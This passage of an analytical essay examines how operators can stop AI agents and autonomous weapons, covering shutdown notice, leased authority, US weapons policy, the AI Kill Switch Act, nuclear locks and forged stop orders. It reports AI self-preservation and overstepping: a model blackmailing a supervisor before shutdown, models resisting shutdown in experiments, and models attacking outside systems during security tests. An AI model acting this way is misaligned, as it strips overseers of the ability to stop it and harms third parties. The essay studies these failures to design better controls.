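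Seven months later Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The incidents of 2026 fit this description. Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for its production models since Opus 4.5, but later models such as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders during security exercises. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

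However, the advice conversations did improve behaviour in situations quite unlike them, including in the broader audits. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

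So poor generalisation isn't inevitable. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that good public tests already measured, and the agents improved their methods by checking them against those tests. Nobody has a comparable test of whether an agent gives up one permission and then stops pursuing the result it can no longer use that permission to reach. Without one, developers can't easily tell whether training has taught this behaviour. They would also have to keep part of any such test out of training to learn anything from the score.

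### Advance notice

An operator also has to decide how much warning to give, because a sudden stop can leave work in a bad state. If the air base agent has isolated eleven of twenty machines, it may need a few minutes to finish or reverse the job and to tell the officer which machines an intruder has reached.

But notice also gives the agent time to resist when its incentive to do so is strongest. In the blackmail scenario as Thorstad retells it, Claude 4 learned that a supervisor would shut it down at 5PM, and it used the time to threaten him. If the shutdown had come without warning, it would have had no chance to bargain. A lease always gives this kind of notice, because the agent knows when its authority will run out.

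A general warning tells the agent from the start that its operator may withdraw any permission at any time, without specifying when, and that complying takes priority. In Palisade Research's original maths experiment, according to Thorstad, telling models to comply with shutdown cut resistance from around 90% to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, though only to 72% in Grok 4. A specific warning gives a time, and only this kind creates an opportunity to act before the deadline.

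The officer can withdraw most of the agent's authority before warning it and still get most of the benefit of a specific warning. First, the firewall and switches stop accepting new isolation orders from the agent. The officer then tells the agent that its authority has ended, except that it has ten minutes to finish or reverse the isolation of the twenty machines. This resembles a category 1 stop on a factory machine, in which the power stays on only until the machine has braked.

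The agent could still misuse those ten minutes, for example by reconnecting a machine that the officer wants isolated or by writing a misleading handover report. If it can read the officer's email, it might also work out that the revocation is coming before the officer acts. If the agent could do serious damage with its remaining permission, it is safer to give no notice and have people clean up the unfinished work.

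### The four designs and the five assumptions

The table shows how far each design restores the assumptions that people make about an off switch, or makes them unnecessary.

| Assumption | Withdrawal at the systems acted on | Leases | Changed preferences | Training to accept correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No change because a stop is coming | Unnecessary at systems that enforce the withdrawal; the agent may try others | Not restored: the agent has a reason to secure renewal | Restored in theory for shutdown; partly achieved in small models | Restored in situations that the training reaches |
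| 2. All authority runs through the switch | Only for systems on the operator's list | Only where systems check the lease and no derived lease outlasts it | Not restored: an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working | Helped if the agent reports everything it holds |
| 3. Reach fixed at installation | Helped by gateways | Not restored: accounts gained elsewhere don't lapse | Not restored | Helped if the agent declines access that nobody granted |
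| 4. Nothing continues after the stop | Late requests fail; requests already accepted may not | Late effects fail if systems check the lease again | Not restored: compensation removes the reason to prepare | Helped if the agent also learns to clean up |
| 5. Tests predict use | Largely restored for the enforcing systems, which engineers can test without the agent | Largely restored for expiry, but not for how the agent seeks renewal | Unknown for agents at work | Weak, especially if training resembles the test |

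## Off switches for weapons and military cyber agents

Since 2012, US policy has required autonomous weapons to have clear deactivation procedures. These procedures were written with fixed automatic systems in mind, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer proposals also cover AI agents, but they rest on some of the same assumptions about what an off switch does.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

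Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. The 2023 version commits the Department of Defense to building AI for weapons with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the engagement or ask an operator, so in effect its authority expires without anyone having to revoke it.

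The 2023 text is out of date if the department met its deadline for updating it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year.

The 2023 directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. This helps keep the weapon's reach fixed, as long as people make the changes. The directive also requires testing for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which might reveal a system that acts differently when it predicts that it will be deactivated, but the directive has no specific provision for such a system.

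The air base agent falls outside the directive, which excludes cyberspace capabilities. It would fall under the White House memorandum, which requires all AI in national security to be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could mean withdrawing one permission or retraining the model a month later.

Congress may put more detail into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require autonomous weapons to have ways to intervene in or terminate their operation, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt.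 The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, making it harder to find out whether a stop mechanism that works in tests also works in use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill in the US House of Representatives about commercial AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The official House record lists it as H.R. 9917, at the introduced stage. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

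The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says the bill also requires the ability to slow a system down. Under the text, the department only has to consider requiring that and other milder measures, such as disabling a single capability or moving work that depends on the AI to a backup.

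After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring the order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill's list of serious incidents includes an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing its activity from a shutdown mechanism. So the bill, unlike the directive, accounts for a system that changes its behaviour because a shutdown is coming. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* objects that clever models may resist by disabling the switch, hiding their motives or copying themselves across the internet. This is a good objection to a switch that relies on the model to stop itself. It is weaker when a company can cut the power to its own servers, though that wouldn't stop a copy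 running on someone else's machine.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face happened during a security test, as did the worst of the other incidents of 2026. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption may no longer cover an agent that has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing an order would have a strong incentive to argue that its agent was still being tested.

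The bill doesn't mention weapons or the Defense Department, which earns no revenue from AI and so isn't a covered company. It could still affect an armed force that rents a model from a covered company, because an order to stop running the model would stop the military's agents too. The White House memorandum, by contrast, calls for contracts ensuring that no company can disable AI that American forces depend on. It can be read as forbidding only what a company does without the government's knowledge and approval, in which case an order from Homeland Security might be acceptable. The military could also run a copy of the model on its own servers, but it would then need its own off switch.

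The table shows which of the five assumptions about off switches each text makes.

| Assumption | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No change because a stop is coming | Makes it | Doesn't make it: interference with a shutdown counts as an incident |
| 2. All authority runs through the switch | Makes it | Makes it: the company's switch is supposed to be enough |
| 3. Reach fixed at installation | Partly secures it with new reviews, but only for changes people make | Doesn't make it: an AI that alters its own safety restrictions counts as an incident |
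| 4. Nothing continues after the stop | Partly secures it with limits on the time and area of an engagement | Makes it: audits check that the company obeyed the order, not that earlier actions have finished taking effect |
| 5. Tests predict use | Makes it, but requires realistic tests and retests after changes | Makes it: companies must maintain the switch but needn't practise using it |

### Permissive action links

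Nuclear weapons use the reverse of an off switch, a lock inside the weapon called a permissive action link that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces held some of the weapons. The soldiers who guard a weapon don't have the code, which comes down the chain of command only if the president authorises use. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

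An off switch works only if a message reaches the system. A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon locked until someone enters an authorization code, so the weapon stays locked if a cable is cut or an officer dies. The link also makes the technical ability to detonate the weapon depend on being granted the authority to do so, whereas most computer systems keep ability and authority separate.

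An operator can apply the same principle to an agent by giving it no authority by default. The air base's firewall could refuse every command from the agent until the officer sends a signed grant. With a lease, that grant would also expire. As with the nuclear lock, whoever holds the power should not also hold the code, so the agent must not be able to read or create the officer's grants.

Much of what makes the nuclear lock effective doesn't apply to an agent, though. A warhead doesn't look for the code, and it has no other way to explode if the lock stays shut. If the firewall blocks an agent, the agent can try a different system, and it may already hold a credential that works there. The lock also controls a single act that almost never happens, whereas the agent may take thousands of small actions a day, too many to require a code for each.

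A permissive action link also doesn't revoke anything after launch. The United States can't recall its ballistic missiles or destroy them in flight, so the decision to send the code is effectively final. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft doesn't forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

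Keeping a nuclear weapon locked by default makes sense because an unauthorised explosion would be much worse than a failure to fire. Defences are different because an enemy may be attacking when the default applies.

### When the link fails

If the officer at the air base loses contact with the firewall, someone must already have decided whether the agent's authority lapses or continues. Let $p$ be the chance that the officer would want to revoke the authority, given that the link has failed. Let $C$ be the harm if unwanted authority continues and $L$ the harm if wanted authority lapses. Continuing is the better default when $pC < (1-p)L$, or

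$$p < \frac{L}{L + C}.$$

Suppose unwanted authority would do four times as much harm as an unwanted lapse. Authority should then continue if $p$ is below 20%.

For the fixed rule that blocks addresses after ten failed logins, a failed link is no evidence of whether the rule is working properly. If the officer would want to revoke the rule in 5% of missions, $p$ is 5% and the rule should keep running.

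An agent may be different, because it can affect the link. Suppose the officer would also want to revoke the agent's authority in 5% of missions, and that in half of those the agent disrupts the link, either to keep its authority or as a side effect of whatever has gone wrong. The half is an invented figure, and the true one could be close to zero. If the link also fails by itself in 10% of all missions, then

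$$p = \frac{0.05 \times 0.55}{0.05 \times 0.55 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 22\%.$$

With the same costs, it is now better to let the agent's authority lapse. But if enemy jamming breaks the link in half of all missions, $p$ falls to about 7%, and the agent should continue. So the difference between the agent and the rule matters most on a network where links rarely fail, because a lost link there is unusual enough to be suspicious.

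The choice is more complicated if the agent disrupts the link on purpose. As with a lease, the agent has no reason to do this once its authority lapses whenever the link is lost, so $p$ returns to 5%. The officer may then be tempted to let authority continue through outages again, which would restore the agent's reason to cause them. It is probably best to choose a default and keep it.

Armed forces often choose something in between, in which a weapon finishes what a person has approved but starts nothing new. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this requirement. In practice the change may be small, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and usually need senior review.

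Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue towards them after losing the radio signal. Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters until it finds something to attack, reportedly selects its own targets without an operator.

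At the air base, the middle course would let the agent keep machines isolated but not isolate additional ones. This course doesn't suit the fixed rule, which only makes new blocks. But those blocks are easy to reverse, so there is less reason to stop the rule.

### Forged orders to stop

Any worker on a factory floor can press the emergency stop, because hardly anyone gains by pressing it without a reason. In a war, the enemy gains from a needless shutdown. A forged order that shuts down a base's defences could be worth more to an attacker than a good way of breaking through them.

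The usual protection against forged orders is a digital signature, which the receiving system checks before it acts. The order also needs a date or a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine order and send it again later. Strict checks also block an officer who has lost the key, so more than one person needs to be able to sign.

If the firewall checks the order, it treats the agent and the fixed rule the same way. It stops accepting commands from either when it receives a valid order, and ignores a forged one. The agent differs from the fixed rule when it receives the order as text, because it then has to judge whether the order is genuine. In the stop experiments, models that readily obeyed unsigned orders were often easy to stop with planted ones too.

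An enemy can also deceive an agent without forging an order. False reports that the intrusion is over, or that the attacking machines belong to an ally, might persuade it to stand down. Such reports don't affect the fixed rule, but an attacker who knows its threshold is ten can easily work around it.

The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and cyberattack among the causes of weapon failure. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the department for deleting a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" from its directive on such weapons. A Pentagon official said the deletion was for technical accuracy. The change seems to matter little for forged orders, since the directive still requires designers to guard against unauthorised interference.

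Signatures don't help if the enemy can get the officer to send a genuine order. US Senator Gallego (2026) made a version of this point in a letter about the planned update to the directive. An incident involving an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace, so adversaries have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing one. At the air base, an intruder could make the agent look so unreliable that the officer switches it off. An intruder could do the same to the fixed rule, but there are fewer ways to make it misbehave, and they are easier to find in advance.

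### Stops that do harm

Suppose a ship's defensive gun is firing at what appears to be a missile five seconds away when someone orders it to stop. The ship will probably be hit if the target is a missile and the gun stops, but continuing to fire risks shooting down the target if it is a friendly aircraft. No switch design can settle which it is. In the directive's definition of failure, the Department of Defense recognises that stopping isn't always the safe choice, explaining that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

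The gun is either searching, tracking or firing, so engineers can work out beforehand what a stop does in each state. The air base's fixed rule is even simpler, because the officer can stop it at any moment and doing so leaves just a list of blocked addresses.

Stopping the agent may interrupt a plan that nobody has seen before. Suppose an intruder has stolen the passwords to 40 servers and the agent is replacing them. If the officer stops it after 25, the intruder can still enter the other 15, and the base's staff may be locked out of the first 25 because the agent hadn't yet sent them the new passwords. A factory machine with a similar problem would get a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine reaches a safe position. But an engineer has to know what that position is, and perhaps only the agent can identify it for a plan it made an hour ago.

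The difference between the agent and the rule matters most here. The officer can reduce this difference by requiring the agent to work in small steps, in this case replacing one password and delivering it before starting on the next. The officer can then reasonably stop the agent between any two steps. The agent should also record the remaining work elsewhere, so that someone can take over without its help.

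Disobedience is also harder to recognise when stopping an agent can cause harm. An agent that asks for two more minutes may be right that stopping now would lock everyone out, or it may have learned to finish whatever it starts. The two requests would look the same to an officer in a hurry. In the stop experiments, some models delayed obeying a verified order because their work was nearly done, even though only a software fix was at stake.

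It helps to have a backup ready to take over. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists switching to a backup system among its milder measures, and would require Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. At the air base, the fixed rule could be part of the backup. It would be a poor defence against a skilled intruder but better than none, so an officer who has lost confidence in the agent should usually leave the rule running.

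### The case for fixed automation and the case for agents

Militaries have long used fixed automation in weapons. Just Security mentions Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A fixed system does one job in the same way each time, so its test results stay informative for longer. The records of target selection and logic that the Senate committee wants are also easier to keep, because the program itself is a record of the logic.

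Arms-control writers mostly argue about whether a person controls the use of force. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for rejecting Anthropic's refusal to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The group took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Human Rights Watch would object just as much to a fixed system that targeted people. But in 2023 it allowed that the Pentagon directive's lighter rules for defences against incoming attacks on bases and ships "may be legitimate". That exception covers operator-supervised weapons aimed at objects, the role in which fixed automation has the longest history.

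Haste is another reason to prefer a fixed system. In the letter, Gallego questions whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks of a new directive, given that the White House also wants to adapt commercial AI for the military and remove barriers to its use. The Pentagon is also rushing uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and robots is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A rushed fixed system can also fail badly, as Knight Capital's router did, but testers at least have a stable program to examine.

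The argument for using agents is that enemies adapt. An attacker who learns that the base blocks an address after ten failed logins will try nine. Someone who notices can lower the threshold to eight, but the attacker may have moved on by then. An agent could notice the pattern and respond within seconds. The think tank CSIS makes a broader version of this argument in *Defining Autonomy*, which says that software rather than drones will decide the next war. *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right.

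Just Security describes Scale AI's plans for "agentic warfare", the company's term for AI that plans, tests and carries out actions in several steps and proposes courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such an agent would fit in the Pentagon's definitions, which are about weapons that select targets. If the agent only makes proposals and a person approves each one, revoking its authority is easy because it has so little. The White House argues that rivals are already deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. This is a reason to want effective systems, but an agent may not be effective if its own side can't reliably stop it.

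The case for agents seems strongest in network defence, where attackers change methods from hour to hour and many defensive actions are reversible. It seems weakest in the last seconds of missile defence, when there is no time to plan and a mistake can't be undone. An agent and a fixed system can also work together. The agent could study the intrusion and propose new rules, each with an end date, which the firewall would apply once the officer approved them. The officer could then revoke the agent's authority without losing the defence it had helped to build. This arrangement gives up some of the agent's speed, which is one of the main reasons for using it.

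### How little is public

There is very little public evidence about AI agents in fielded weapons, and none of the experiments or incidents described so far involved one. Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. Even a weapon that selects its own targets isn't necessarily a planning agent. The V2U reportedly recognises targets and attacks them, a much simpler task than making a new plan when someone withdraws its permission.

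The Pentagon rarely explains how it applies its directive on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) calls it "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the directive covers. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

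A weapon's public description may also not match how soldiers use it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision on each target. If only policy requires the operator to make that decision, a commander could widen the drone's authority without changing the drone, and outsiders might not find out.

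The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository recorded every order to stop and what happened next, it could provide the first real data on whether military AI stops when told to, though much of that data would presumably be secret.
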